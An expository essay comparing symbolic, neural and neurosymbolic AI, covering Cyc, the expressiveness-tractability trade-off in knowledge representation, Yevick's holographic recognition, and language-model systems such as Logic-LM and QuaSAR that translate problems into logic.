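# Flexible Abstraction and Computational Cost in Symbolic, Neural and Combined AI

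## What symbolic and neural systems are, and what flexibility can cost

In symbolic artificial intelligence (AI), people write knowledge as explicit expressions, such as logical formulas, if-then rules or lines of code, and a program draws conclusions by manipulating those expressions according to their form. Neural AI uses neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs fit the data. Large language models (LLMs), which chatbots such as ChatGPT use, are neural networks. Neurosymbolic systems combine the symbolic and neural approaches.

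Symbolic methods led at first. Neural networks overtook them in the early 2010s, and interest in combining the two rose sharply from about 2021, as the journalist Nicola Jones reported in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025). Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026) give the usual reason for combining them in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*. Symbolic reasoning is sound, meaning that its conclusions are valid as long as its formal premises hold, but it breaks down when information is incomplete and becomes intractable in open-ended settings. Neural networks learn well from noisy data but often lack explicit reasoning.

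### One fact, written three ways

Take the belief that people love their children, an example Jones borrows from Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write common sense down in logic. In first-order logic, the standard logic of objects, relations and "for all", it becomes

$$\forall x\,\forall y\;\bigl(\text{Person}(x)\wedge \text{ChildOf}(y,x)\rightarrow \text{Loves}(x,y)\bigr)$$

A program might have two rules. The first is that, for any x and y, if x is a person and y is a child of x, then x loves y. The second is that anyone who sees someone they love smiles. Given the facts that Ana is a person, that Ben is her child and that she sees him, the program can derive that Ana loves Ben, and from this that she smiles, without understanding what love or smiling is. It can do the same for a million other parents, and a reader can inspect every step.

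Carl, however, does not love his daughter. Adding this fact to the store creates a contradiction with the formula, and classical logic permits any conclusion from a contradiction. Someone has to add a condition about estrangement, and later another about parents who never met the child. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, whom Jones interviewed, values symbols because they carry knowledge from one situation to another. That generality reduces accuracy when a rule has many exceptions.

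The English sentence "People love their children" still works in Carl's case. An English speaker understands it as a generalisation that allows exceptions, and easily extends it to an adopted son. But the sentence comes with no procedure for applying it. It doesn't specify how many exceptions are too many, or whether "children" includes a 40-year-old stepson, so two careful readers may disagree.

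A network turns the sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that is typically hundreds or thousands long. Suppose, with three invented numbers each, that "People love their children" becomes (0.8, 0.5, 0.1), "Parents adore their kids" becomes (0.7, 0.6, 0.2) and "The bus is late" becomes (−0.2, 0.1, 0.9). The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It comes to 0.98 for the two sentences about parents and −0.02 for the first sentence and the bus. The network can therefore carry what it has learned from one wording to another that nobody listed in advance. On the other hand, no single number in the list stands for "love" or for "all", and "People do not love their children", with the same topic and nearly the same words, may land close by as well. A formula and its negation cannot both be true, whereas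 nothing in the geometry forbids two opposed sentences from being neighbours. (Some researchers argue that large networks nonetheless come to manipulate symbols internally.)

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) places such representations on a spectrum, with a network's vectors at one end, natural language near the middle and formal symbols with unambiguous meaning at the other end. With formal symbols, people often have to specify everything by hand.

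### Flexibility and partly formal meaning

An abstraction is a description that keeps what matters for a task and drops the rest. The formula above keeps parenthood and drops Ana's age, job and temper. Flexibility of abstraction is how readily a system forms, changes or recombines its abstractions when given an atypical task. A task is atypical if its rules, content or size differ from what the designers or the training data covered. Whether a foster mother will smile is an atypical question for the rule about parents, because ChildOf has no entry for her. A seating puzzle with 200 guests is atypical for a network trained only on puzzles with ten.

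Weakly formalised meaning lies between the formula and the sentence because it has some explicit structure but still takes some judgement to interpret. A programmer might store a record with fields for the relation "loves", the parent and the child, plus the comment "usually; check for estrangement". A program can search and combine such records by their fields, but a person or a language model has to judge what the comment implies for Carl.

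Fuzzy logic is easy to confuse with this, but its sentences have completely formal meanings. It replaces true and false with any number from 0 to 1. In *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, De Smet and De Raedt (2025) use the example that happiness requires a coffee or a publication, $h \Rightarrow (c \vee p)$. In one common version of fuzzy logic, this sentence has the truth value $\min(1,\,1-h+\min(1,\,c+p))$. If happiness is 1 and the other two are 0.5 each, the sentence is fully true, because the two halves add up to 1. That result may seem counterintuitive, but calculating it requires no judgement.

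Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal language such as logic or code. A program that turned "People love their children" into the formula above would have used "all" where most speakers mean "normally". Later steps of logic could not recover the lost meaning, because a solver, a program that finds values satisfying formal constraints or proves that none exist, works only on the formula it receives.

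### Training, answering and writing things down

Computational cost is the computation, time, energy or money that goes into training a system or getting an answer from it. It excludes the human labour of writing knowledge down, which designers can often trade against training. Jiayuan Mao, who had just completed a doctorate at MIT when Jones interviewed her, built a system in which a network picks out the objects in a scene and a symbolic algorithm handles relational questions, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She told Jones that a pure network would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, that her system needs a tenth of that, and that with 1% of the examples it still reaches 92%. These are her own figures, and they cover only the number of examples, not the work of designing the symbolic part.

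Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, doubts that such work is worthwhile. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that methods built on human insight have repeatedly lost to methods that use more computation for search and learning. Chess only partly supports his argument. Early programs built on human strategies lost to programs given large amounts of game data, but Stockfish, the strongest program at the time of Jones's article, combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of legal moves.

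Answering can also take a lot of computation, especially when a system has to search. The tree of possible moves in Go contains about 10<sup>170</sup> positions, according to Scientific American, and DeepMind's AlphaGo narrowed the search by using a network to predict which few moves were worth considering. Raw perception is even harder for a purely logical system. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), Vaishak Belle and Gary Marcus, two advocates of combined systems, give the example of a black-and-white image of 16 × 16 pixels. Any such image can be described with 256 propositions, one per pixel, rather than the 2<sup>256</sup> they claim it requires. But there are 2<sup>256</sup> possible images, and a rule for "this is a cat" would have to sort them all, which is far too many for anyone to write the rule by listing them.

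### How fast the work grows

Computer scientists classify problems by how the work grows with the size *n* of the input. The number of steps in a polynomial-time method grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Checking the rule about parents against a complete register of *n* people takes polynomial time, because there are *n*² pairs to check, or 10,000 for a hundred people. Trying every combination of *n* yes-or-no facts takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. With a hundred facts, a machine that tried a billion combinations a second would need about 40 trillion years.

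For NP-hard problems, nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works on every input. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem SAT solvers address, which asks whether some way of setting each symbol to true or false makes a given formula true. A proposed setting is quick to check. A fast general method for finding one would yield fast methods for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most researchers believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and SAT solvers easily solve many very large practical formulas.

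#P-hard problems (pronounced "sharp P") are at least as hard as counting all the solutions. The sentence about coffee has three symbols and so eight possible settings, of which seven make it true. The exception is happiness with neither coffee nor publication. Counting can be hard even where finding is easy. If every constraint has the form "this or that", a fast method finds a solution whenever there is one, yet counting the solutions remains #P-hard.

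A problem is undecidable when no program can give the right yes or no answer on every input, however long it runs. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that it is undecidable whether a conclusion follows from premises in first-order logic. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if the conclusion follows, but it may never end if the conclusion does not.

A neural network is subject to the same limits. It can return an answer to any question after a fixed amount of computation, but if the standard complexity conjectures are right, a network of modest size that does so on a large NP-hard problem must sometimes be wrong.

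### Yevick's two ways of recognising a thing

The mathematician Miriam Yevick argued early on that neither kind of representation is the most efficient for every task. Her 1975 paper *Holographic or Fourier Logic* describes a system whose objects are patterns on transparencies and whose basic operations are recording a hologram and filtering light through it. A hologram stores a whole pattern at once. When light from an unknown pattern passes through it, a match shows up as a bright spot. The spot is a physical correlation, equivalent to sliding one pattern over the other and counting the points that coincide at each shift.

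For example, the plain bar 1111, laid over a copy of itself, has four coincidences, then three, two and one as the copy slides away, so its peak is blurred. The irregular pattern 1100101 also has four 1s, but every shift from one to six places leaves exactly one coincidence, so its peak is sharp. The bar is easier to describe, though, because it is just "four in a row", while the irregular pattern needs a list of positions.

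Yevick explained the consequence in a 1978 commentary, using the outlines of rectangles as examples of simple objects and those of Chinese characters as examples of complex ones. A simple object has a short description and gives a diffuse spot, so it is easier to identify by description. A complex object needs a long description and gives a sharp spot, so it is easier to identify by matching the whole pattern.

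The reasoning holds for optical patterns, but its scope is limited. A hologram can match only what somebody has already recorded, and a simple correlation filter can recognize a pattern that has moved but works poorly when the pattern has rotated or changed size. Whole-pattern matching therefore takes little computation on familiar material, but an atypical task may not involve any. Modern networks learn features from many examples instead of storing one template per object, so they only loosely resemble her holograms.

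Yevick also speculated that people constantly shift between the two modes, compressing a familiar scene into a single unit and taking an unfamiliar one apart by describing it. *What Miriam Yevick Saw* (Benzon, 2025) builds on that idea, though Benzon acknowledges that, as far as he knows, nobody has done the mathematics needed to extend her result from vision to thought in general. He looked for citations of her work in the current literature and found none. He guesses that it was overlooked because it appeared at the height of symbolic AI and relied on an optical medium with no practical use in the field.

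### What counts as neurosymbolic

Yevick's argument favours using both modes, but people who agree on that still disagree about which systems do so. De Smet and De Raedt keep to a strict reading, which they take from Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luis Lamb: the term covers research that integrates neural learning with symbolic knowledge and logical reasoning "in a principled way". They then make it exact. A neurosymbolic model has a logical language and a belief function, usually a network, that puts a weight on each possible setting of the symbols. When the settings are finite in number, inference is the sum

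$$F_\theta(\varphi)=\sum_{\omega} l(\varphi,\omega)\,b_\theta(\varphi,\omega)$$

where $\omega$ runs over the settings, $l$ is 1 if the formula $\varphi$ holds in that setting and 0 if it does not, and $b_\theta$ is the network's weight. Suppose a network looks at a camera image from a mathematics department and gives probabilities of 0.9 for happiness, 0.5 for coffee and 0.2 for a publication, which the model treats as independent. The one setting that violates the sentence has probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36, so the sentence holds with probability 0.64. Training can push that number up by adjusting the network, which is how the logic shapes the learning, though computing the sum exactly is #P-hard in general.

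Looser readings go back at least to Henry Kautz's list of six types, which Scaraggi and colleagues summarise. The list begins with ordinary neural networks and ends with a complete fusion that Kautz said nobody had built. The types in between include symbolic searches that use a network for guidance, as AlphaGo does, and networks with logical rules encoded in their weights or training objective. Belle and Marcus also describe the field as a "broad church" and include language models that call a code interpreter. In a footnote, they leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver.

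Marcus goes further in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, which he wrote alone. He discusses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which is a language model inside a program that lets it write and run code. In its leaked source code, he points to a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, inside a deterministic loop. He considers this classical symbolic AI and the reason the product works so well: "It's better because it is neurosymbolic."

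Claude Code is not neurosymbolic under the strict definition. Its if-then branches, as Marcus describes them, match patterns and direct the program. They are not logical formulas to which the network assigns beliefs, and no logical inference of that kind connects them to its learning. If conditional branches were enough, almost every network in commercial use would be neurosymbolic, since almost all of them run inside ordinary software. Chiatti and colleagues accept something close to that consequence, calling industrial products that surround networks with procedural code "implicitly neurosymbolic" and tool-using language models "increasingly neurosymbolic". Garcez and Lamb, who wrote the strict definition, are among the co-authors, so even its original defenders now accept a broader use of the term.

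Marcus's causal claim has less support than his classification. The leak establishes that the symbolic code exists, but not that it accounts for the agent's quality. To show that, someone would have to run the same model with and without the code, then compare the difference with the improvement from using a stronger model in the same program.

Under the loose definition, every good coding agent is evidence for combining networks with symbols, but under the strict one it tells us little about combining logic with learning. Running code also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because an interpreter runs whatever the model wrote, including code for the wrong problem. *Position* (2026), a paper on certified correctness in constraint solving, grants that tool use is a valid form of symbolic integration but calls current practice unprincipled. It cites failures reported in 2024, in which models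 answered without calling the tool, mistranslated the problem into the solver's language, or ignored a correct result that contradicted their guess. It proposes using formal conditions to decide when to call the solver and treating the solver's output as authoritative.

Someone choosing between such systems would need to know whether symbols with only partly formalised meaning make a system more flexible, how much computation that flexibility requires when the task is atypical, and whether joining symbolic and neural methods makes a system's behaviour safer. Neither definition answers these questions. Nine cases supply evidence, from Cyc's hand-written common sense to proposals for AI whose safety would rest on mathematical proof.

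## Cyc: common sense written by hand in logic

Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd started Cyc in 1984 to give computers the knowledge that writers assume every reader already has. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) gave examples: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Encyclopedias leave such facts out because readers would find them confusing or insulting.

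Lenat thought that AI was stuck because a program needs common sense to read, but can't pick up common sense from books until it can read. For example, in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. A reader needs common sense, not just grammar, to tell which. Lenat's solution was to write about a million statements by hand. He expected that from the mid-1990s the program would acquire more through reading and machine learning.

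### Noses, hearts and contexts

Cyc's first notation used frames, which are records with named slots for a thing's attributes. Frames were awkward for relations among three things ("Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio") and for beliefs about other people's wishes. By the late 1980s Lenat's team had moved to CycL, a language whose extensions to first-order logic include statements about other statements. Writing in logic also removes ambiguities that English leaves to the reader. "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but only the king is the same person for every Swede.

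Another of Lenat's examples is that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. In CycL-like notation, with invented names for the relations, the half about noses might be:

```
(implies
  (and (isa ?viewer Person)
       (isa ?other Person)
       (near ?viewer ?other)
       (noseOf ?other ?nose))
  (canSee ?viewer ?nose))
```

The words with question marks are variables. If two people are near each other, the rule implies that the viewer can see the other's nose. This rule fails in the dark, when the viewer is blind, and when the other person has turned away or is wearing a scarf, and the companion rule about hearts fails during heart surgery.

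Cyc handles some of these exceptions with contexts, which its developers also call microtheories. Each is a set of statements that share assumptions and should be consistent with one another. Lenat describes one that assumes healthy, sighted people and enough light, so the rule about noses doesn't have to mention those conditions. The statement "You cannot see anything" can belong to a separate context for total darkness without contradicting that rule. Before Cyc uses a statement from one context in another, it adds whatever assumptions the two don't share. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) count about 10,000 named contexts, including one for Star Wars, where Jedi exist.

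Within a context, Cyc treats almost every statement as true by default and weighs arguments for and against a conclusion. Suppose most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, and Fred is a Spaniard living in Vitoria. Cyc finds an argument for each language and chooses Basque, because the rule about Vitoria is more specific. Lenat's team originally attached a numerical certainty to each statement. They gave this up because nobody knew the real probabilities, and people who build such systems end up adjusting the fifth decimal place to make one rule override another.

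Cyc will still infer that a nose behind a scarf is visible unless somebody has written a relevant rule. One rule about opaque coverings would handle scarves, masks and curtains, which is why Cyc's staff generalised each fact as far as they could before entering it. For example, they could turn "different horses don't share a leg" into "different physical objects don't share physical parts". People use their judgement to decide how far to generalise a fact before entering it. Afterwards, the program has only the formal statement and its formal exceptions, so Cyc makes little use of weakly formalised meaning.

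Defaults also weaken long arguments. If each of a hundred steps were right 99% of the time and the errors were independent, all hundred would be right only about 37% of the time. Lenat and Marcus accept that although each step is valid, the result is "just a strong argument" rather than a theorem.

### Two thousand person-years

By 1995 Lenat's team had spent 100 person-years on Cyc and written about a million axioms (general statements the program takes as given) using about 100,000 concepts. By 2023, according to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc held tens of millions of hand-written assertions and had taken 2,000 person-years. Liu's critical history, *Cyc*, puts the total at 30 million rules and $200 million. The US military had invested $25 million in the project by 2002, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002).

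At 2,000 working hours a year, these figures come to about 12 minutes per axiom up to 1995 and about 8 minutes afterwards. The comparison is rough, since the staff also wrote software and the quality of axioms varies. Lenat called the number of axioms a red herring, because one good rule can replace a vast number of narrow ones. Cyc would have needed on the order of a hundred million rules like "no moose is a mouse" to keep the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing apart. Its staff instead loaded the standard biological taxonomy and added a single rule that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other. Even so, if Cyc had begun to gain most of its axioms by reading instead of from people typing them in the mid-1990s, the labour per axiom should have fallen by much more than a third.

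Cycorp, the company that took over the project, tried larger teams and generally found that total output fell because the work became less coherent and the chains of reporting grew longer.

### Why an expressive language is slow

Lenat and Marcus work through an example in which a program must determine whether someone watching their daughter take her first step is smiling. The program assumes that the person is not smiling and combines statements two at a time until it reaches a contradiction. For example, it combines "a daughter is a child" with "people love their children" to get "people love their daughters". The proof uses six common-sense rules and takes fewer than a dozen steps.

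A finished proof contains only the combinations of statements that helped, but the program had to find them among all the others. Thirty million statements form about 450 trillion pairs. Indexes rule out most of these pairs, but every new conclusion can combine with everything already stored. Lenat and Marcus estimate that one step from Cyc's knowledge could produce tens of billions of new conclusions, and a few more steps could produce trillions of trillions.

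Greater expressiveness makes the search harder. From "every person has a mother, who is also a person", a program can derive a mother, a grandmother, and so on without end. This is one way a search in first-order logic can run forever when the conclusion doesn't follow. Higher-order logic also allows "for all" to range over properties and relations. On its standard reading, no program can generate all its valid conclusions, even with unlimited time.

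### One operator too many

The usual remedy is a weaker language. Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, showed how little expressive power it takes to make inference intractable. Their language, FL, describes concepts with four operators:

- (AND adult male person) describes anything that is all three.
- (ALL child doctor) describes anything whose every child is a doctor, including anything with no children.
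- (SOME child) describes anything with at least one child.
- (RESTR child male) narrows a relation, here from "child" to "son".

One concept subsumes another if the structure of their descriptions alone guarantees that everything that fits the second also fits the first. For example, "person" subsumes "person whose children are all doctors".

Without RESTR, a short procedure decides every such question. Suppose we ask whether (AND person (ALL child doctor)) subsumes (AND (AND person male) (ALL child doctor) (ALL child rich)). The procedure first removes nested ANDs, then merges the two statements about children, which turns the second description into (AND person male (ALL child (AND doctor rich))). Finally, it looks for a counterpart to each part of the first description. It finds "person" directly. For the children, it runs again to check whether "doctor" subsumes "doctor and rich", which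 it does, so the answer is yes. At worst, the procedure compares every part of one description with every part of the other, so the work grows with the square of their length.

With RESTR, comparing part with part no longer works. Consider this description:

```
(AND (ALL (RESTR friend (SOME (RESTR child male))) rich)
     (ALL (RESTR friend (ALL (RESTR child male) lawyer)) rich))
```

It describes someone whose friends are rich if they have a son, and also rich if all their sons are lawyers. All the friends must therefore be rich. Those with a son are rich by the first line. Those without one are rich by the second, because "all their sons are lawyers" is trivially true of people with no sons. Neither line matches (ALL friend rich) on its own, so a procedure has to consider both cases to find the answer. The number of cases doubles with each independent yes-or-no distinction, so thirty distinctions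 give more than a billion cases.

Brachman and Levesque gave a strong reason to doubt that a fast method exists, even one that avoids listing the cases. They found a quick way to translate any question about whether one propositional sentence implies another into a question about subsumption in FL. A fast method for FL would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly. Subsumption in FL is co-NP-complete, which makes it as hard as proving that a propositional formula has no solution. In lecture slides two decades later, Brachman and Levesque (2005) named the need for case analysis as a major source of difficulty.

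An operator's apparent simplicity is a poor guide to how much computation it requires. Brachman and Levesque could add number restrictions and chains of relations to the version without RESTR, enough to describe "a person with at least two grandchildren", and subsumption stayed fast. Levesque and Brachman (1985) concluded in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* that no single language is best, and that languages occupy more or less interesting positions on the trade-off between expressiveness and speed. For general-purpose systems, they recommended leaving out operators that make the worst case slow, because a life-or-death application can't rely on good average speed.

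### What the fast languages left out

Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, replied that a language restricted in this way is no longer general-purpose. They had worked with NIKL, one of a family of systems with restricted languages, and they listed ordinary concepts that such languages can't define. These languages had no "or", so they couldn't define a legally employable person in the United States, who is someone of employable age who is a citizen *or* a legal immigrant. They also had no "not", so they couldn't define an unemployed person as one who is *not* employed. Doctors call high blood pressure "essential" when it has none of the known causes, and defining that needs both words.

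A user can still enter such a concept as a primitive, a name without a definition, but the system then can't recognise an instance from its features. For example, it can't infer that a citizen of employable age is legally employable, although recognising things from their descriptions was a main purpose of these systems. NIKL let users declare that "happy" and "unhappy" were mutually exclusive and together covered every emotional state, but its classifier didn't use such declarations. It therefore couldn't distinguish "unhappy" from "emotional state" and merged the two.

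Users who need the missing meaning have to build it outside the system, where inference can become slow again and each application ends up with its own conventions. Doyle and Patil proposed offering the full language and accepting that the system will miss some conclusions. They would weigh the value of its answers against the resources needed to produce them, because an operator that is slow in the worst case may do little harm when people use it sparingly.

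Doyle and Patil's examples are consistent with the theorem. Many of them are concepts defined with "or" and "not", which bring in case analysis, so reasoning with them takes a lot of computation in general. But people need such concepts often enough that leaving them out also causes problems. A restricted language makes sense when a late answer is dangerous and the designers can list the needed concepts in advance, but nobody can make that list for atypical tasks.

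### Eleven hundred specialised reasoners

Cyc's developers kept its expressive language, CycL, and sought speed through specialised reasoning modules. Cyc holds every assertion in CycL and can also store it in other forms, each suited to a particular module. It had 20 such modules in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

One module handles transitive relations, such as location. To prove that Austin is in the Milky Way, a general prover might have to follow dozens of links from city to state to country and so on. The module stores every pair in advance and looks the answer up in one step. This takes more memory, since a chain of 30 nested places needs 435 stored pairs instead of 29 links. Other modules solve sets of linear equations, apply the quadratic formula or balance chemical equations. Cyc picks the most efficient module that can make progress, adds its result to the problem and repeats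 until it has an answer or runs out of time.

Cyc used a general theorem prover for CycL only as a last resort. Lenat wrote in a footnote that more than a million queries in a row had reached the prover and timed out, and that this had been happening for decades. His team turned the prover off about ten years before the paper, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

This undercuts the claim in the paper's abstract that Cyc had overcome the trade-off and could reason in higher-order logic in real time. CycL can express almost anything, but Cyc can answer only the questions its modules cover. Lenat had acknowledged in 1995 that the project gave up completeness, the guarantee of finding every conclusion that follows, for expressiveness and efficiency. Doyle and Patil had recommended much the same compromise.

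Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces hundred-step arguments in seconds, and that a typical laptop can compute almost instantly how many thumbs Lincoln's maternal grandmother's mother had. They also concede that Cyc is often not fast enough and is slower than a chatbot. They give no timings on a shared test, so outsiders can't tell how often Cyc is fast or slow.

In some new applications, Cyc got the right answers but far too slowly. The team would then show Cyc's chain of steps to human experts, ask how they avoided such cumbersome reasoning, and often write a new module based on their answers. Reducing the computation for an atypical task therefore took human labour, and the task had to wait until somebody had done that work.

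### Computation or labour?

Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, had the impression that Lenat at first saw searching for correct inferences as the main problem. General search did fail because it took too much computation, and faster computers would have changed little. If the work doubles with every extra yes-or-no fact, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more facts in the same time. That fits Lenat's report that the prover kept timing out for decades, even as computers became vastly faster.

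The larger plan failed for a different reason. Even an instant prover would have lacked the fact about the scarf. Lenat had expected hand-written knowledge to reach a critical mass, after which the program would learn by reading. In 1995 he wrote that the project was approaching this point. In 2023 people still checked each axiom by hand, and he and Marcus described Cyc's understanding of English as often not good enough. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes passages from Liu's history that describe repeated predictions of a breakthrough that never came. Liu calls the project a failure and finds no evidence of general intelligence in it, and he says Cycorp's secrecy made the lack of evidence worse. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm, possibly because the system was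 closed.

Cyc found customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work with the Cleveland Clinic on a system that would find patients for clinical studies from plain English requests and explain its choices. In Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, credits it with lasting techniques for representing context and reasoning at scale. In Marcus's obituary *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, a researcher whose group had used Cyc's representations for decades calls it the most expressive knowledge base there is, though neither this researcher nor Guha claims that Cyc learned to read.

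In the article that Scientific American reprinted from Nature, Leslie Kaelbling calls Cyc's attempt to turn common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea". Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that computation beats hand-coded insight, also counts against Cyc's approach. He said in 2025 that the lesson still applies, and that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". The labour that Cyc required supports his argument. Cyc's theorem prover fits it less well, because more computation did not fix the general search, while the hand-built modules produced answers.

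Sutton's critics can also reply, regardless of Cyc's record, that symbols needn't be written by hand. Jiayuan Mao hopes for systems that invent their own symbolic representations. A knowledge base can also grow much larger if it uses a simpler language. Google's Knowledge Graph, which Cyc helped inspire, holds more than 500 billion facts, compared with Cyc's roughly 25 million axioms. But knowledge graphs generally can't express rules with nested quantifiers, like the one about Swedes and their mothers.

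Lenat and Marcus wanted to combine symbolic and neural AI. They listed 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI needs, such as explaining its answers, revising its beliefs and keeping track of context, and argued that language models lacked most of them. They suggested that Cyc could check a model's claims or generate millions of obvious sentences for training, since hardly anyone writes down statements such as "people believe cats can breathe".

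They had already tried something similar with statistical findings. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers used statistics to find possible links between mutations and diseases. Many of these links were spurious, so Cyc searched for a causal chain that could explain each one. A chain might also predict something researchers could look for in the patient records, such as slightly raised vitamin D. Lenat and Marcus say that explaining a given link was exponentially faster than having Cyc search for causal chains unguided. They had no comparable results for Cyc combined with a language model.

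Lenat and Marcus also hoped that language models could take over some of the authoring. They asked GPT-3, an early model from OpenAI, to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris into CycL. The result amazed the Cyc team until they noticed that it had the date touching the object. Lenat and Marcus still thought that having Cyc repair such drafts might take less work than having it translate English unaided.

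## Language models that formalise only part of a text

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to translate each new problem into logic as it arrived, a bigger job than drafting entries for Cyc, so people wrote only a handful of sample translations. Later systems formalise less of the text and leave the rest in English. They can be used to test whether weakly formalised meaning makes a system more flexible, and how many model calls that flexibility takes.

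### Translating everything

Suppose a website's moderators follow the rule "remove insults to private persons unless quoted to condemn them". Somebody posts: "My landlord called the woman downstairs a cow. He's a pig." The poster quotes "cow" to condemn it, but "pig" is the poster's own insult, so the moderators should remove the post.

A full translation of the rule might be

$$\forall m\,\forall i\,\forall p\;\bigl(\text{Contains}(m,i)\wedge \text{Insults}(i,p)\wedge \text{Private}(p)\wedge \neg\text{Condemned}(i)\rightarrow \text{Remove}(m)\bigr)$$

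where *m* is a message, *i* an insulting phrase and *p* a person. The model also has to turn the post into facts, such as that "pig" insults the landlord and that the landlord is a private person. A theorem prover can then derive that the post must go. If the model forgets to state that the poster does not condemn "pig", the prover can't derive this, and its answer is "unknown".

Logic-LM works in three steps:

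1. A language model reads the problem, the grammar of a formal language and one to five sample translations, then writes formulas.
2. A solver computes an answer from the formulas. If it rejects one, the model gets the error message and tries again.
3. A fixed rule or a language model turns the solver's output back into English.

Pan and colleagues picked a solver in advance for each type of problem in their five datasets. For example, they used a theorem prover for first-order logic and Microsoft's Z3 for questions from the US law school admission test. They compared their system with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes intermediate steps in English before it answers.

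With GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, translation scored higher than chain of thought on four of the five datasets, including object-ordering puzzles (87.6% against 75.3%) and the law school questions (43.0% against 35.1%). On PrOntoQA, a set of artificial five-step deductions, it scored lower, at 83.2% against 98.8%. The average gain was about five percentage points. On another dataset, the advantage over chain of thought grew from 7% on questions that needed no inference to 39% on those that needed the deepest inference, because extra steps are easy for a solver.

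Many formulas did not run. GPT-4's first formulas ran for 79.9% of the problems in FOLIO, which experts wrote in natural English, but for only 32.6% of the law school questions. One invalid formula stated that Subway's rating was *y* and that *y* was above 9, without specifying whether it meant some *y* or every *y*. Feeding error messages back to the model raised these shares to 85.8% and 39.8%. When no formula ran, the system used chain of thought instead, so chain of thought produced most of the law school answers.

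Other formulas ran but had the wrong meaning. Every PrOntoQA formula ran, yet one answer in six was wrong. In another dataset, GPT-4 confused "above" with "below" and put Dan and Eve in the wrong order. Error messages can't catch such mistakes because they report only errors in grammar. In the moderation rule, the model might attach the exception to the message and write ¬Condemned(*m*) instead of ¬Condemned(*i*). That formula is just as grammatical, but the landlord post contains a condemned quotation, so the prover would no longer derive that the post must be removed.

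Some words also have no sharp definition. For example, it is unclear whether a landlord with 400 flats, whom the local paper once wrote about, is a private person, but logic requires a yes or a no. A moderator could define the term, say by number of followers, and accept some absurd results. Otherwise the model has to decide while translating, and the solver treats its decision as a fact. Full translation therefore moves the judgement to a step that the solver can't check. Commercial software that translates company policies into logic has the same problem.

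### A few symbols and no solver

Ranaldi, Valentino and colleagues (2025) used symbols without a solver in *Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Quasi-Symbolic Abstractions*. Their method, QuaSAR, uses a single prompt to request four things in one reply: a list of the relevant predicates, variables and constants; a restatement of the problem that mixes symbols with English; a step-by-step solution; and a short final answer.

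One of their examples concerns a fog bank that covers 10 miles in 75 minutes, with a wind whose speed will halve in an hour. The question is how long the fog takes to cover a quarter of a city 72 miles across. GPT-4o first names the quantities: a target of 18 miles, an initial speed of 2/15 of a mile per minute, and half that speed after 60 minutes. It then splits the problem into two phases. The fog covers 8 miles in the first hour and needs 150 minutes for the other 10, so the answer is 210 minutes. No formula justifies the assumption that the fog slows exactly as much as the wind, which comes from the model's reading of the English. (The appendix contrasts this with a chain-of-thought answer of 150 minutes, but that answer mentions an instruction to give a wrong result, so the contrast proves nothing.)

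For the landlord post, the reply might define *i*₁ as "cow" and *i*₂ as "pig" and note that the poster condemns only *i*₁. It might then add in English that the landlord seems to be a private person because nothing suggests a public role. A reader can follow and dispute each point, but no program checks them.

Ranaldi and colleagues wanted to separate the form of an argument from its subject matter, since familiar content can mislead a model. Their robustness tests support this approach to some extent. On a set of school maths problems with superficial changes, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 4.7 points with chain of thought and by 1.2 with QuaSAR. Shuffling the options in a multiple-choice test lowered accuracy by more than a point with chain of thought and not at all with QuaSAR.

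According to the paper's introduction, QuaSAR improves GPT-4o's accuracy by 8% on average over chain of thought, but the gains in its results table average about 3.8 points across seven benchmarks. They range from 2 points on GSM8K to 6.7 on SVAMP, both sets of school maths problems. Removing the formalisation step lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 3.5 points on five benchmarks, roughly as much as the whole method had raised it. Removing the step-by-step solution lowered it by about the same amount, so the gains can't be attributed to formalisation alone.

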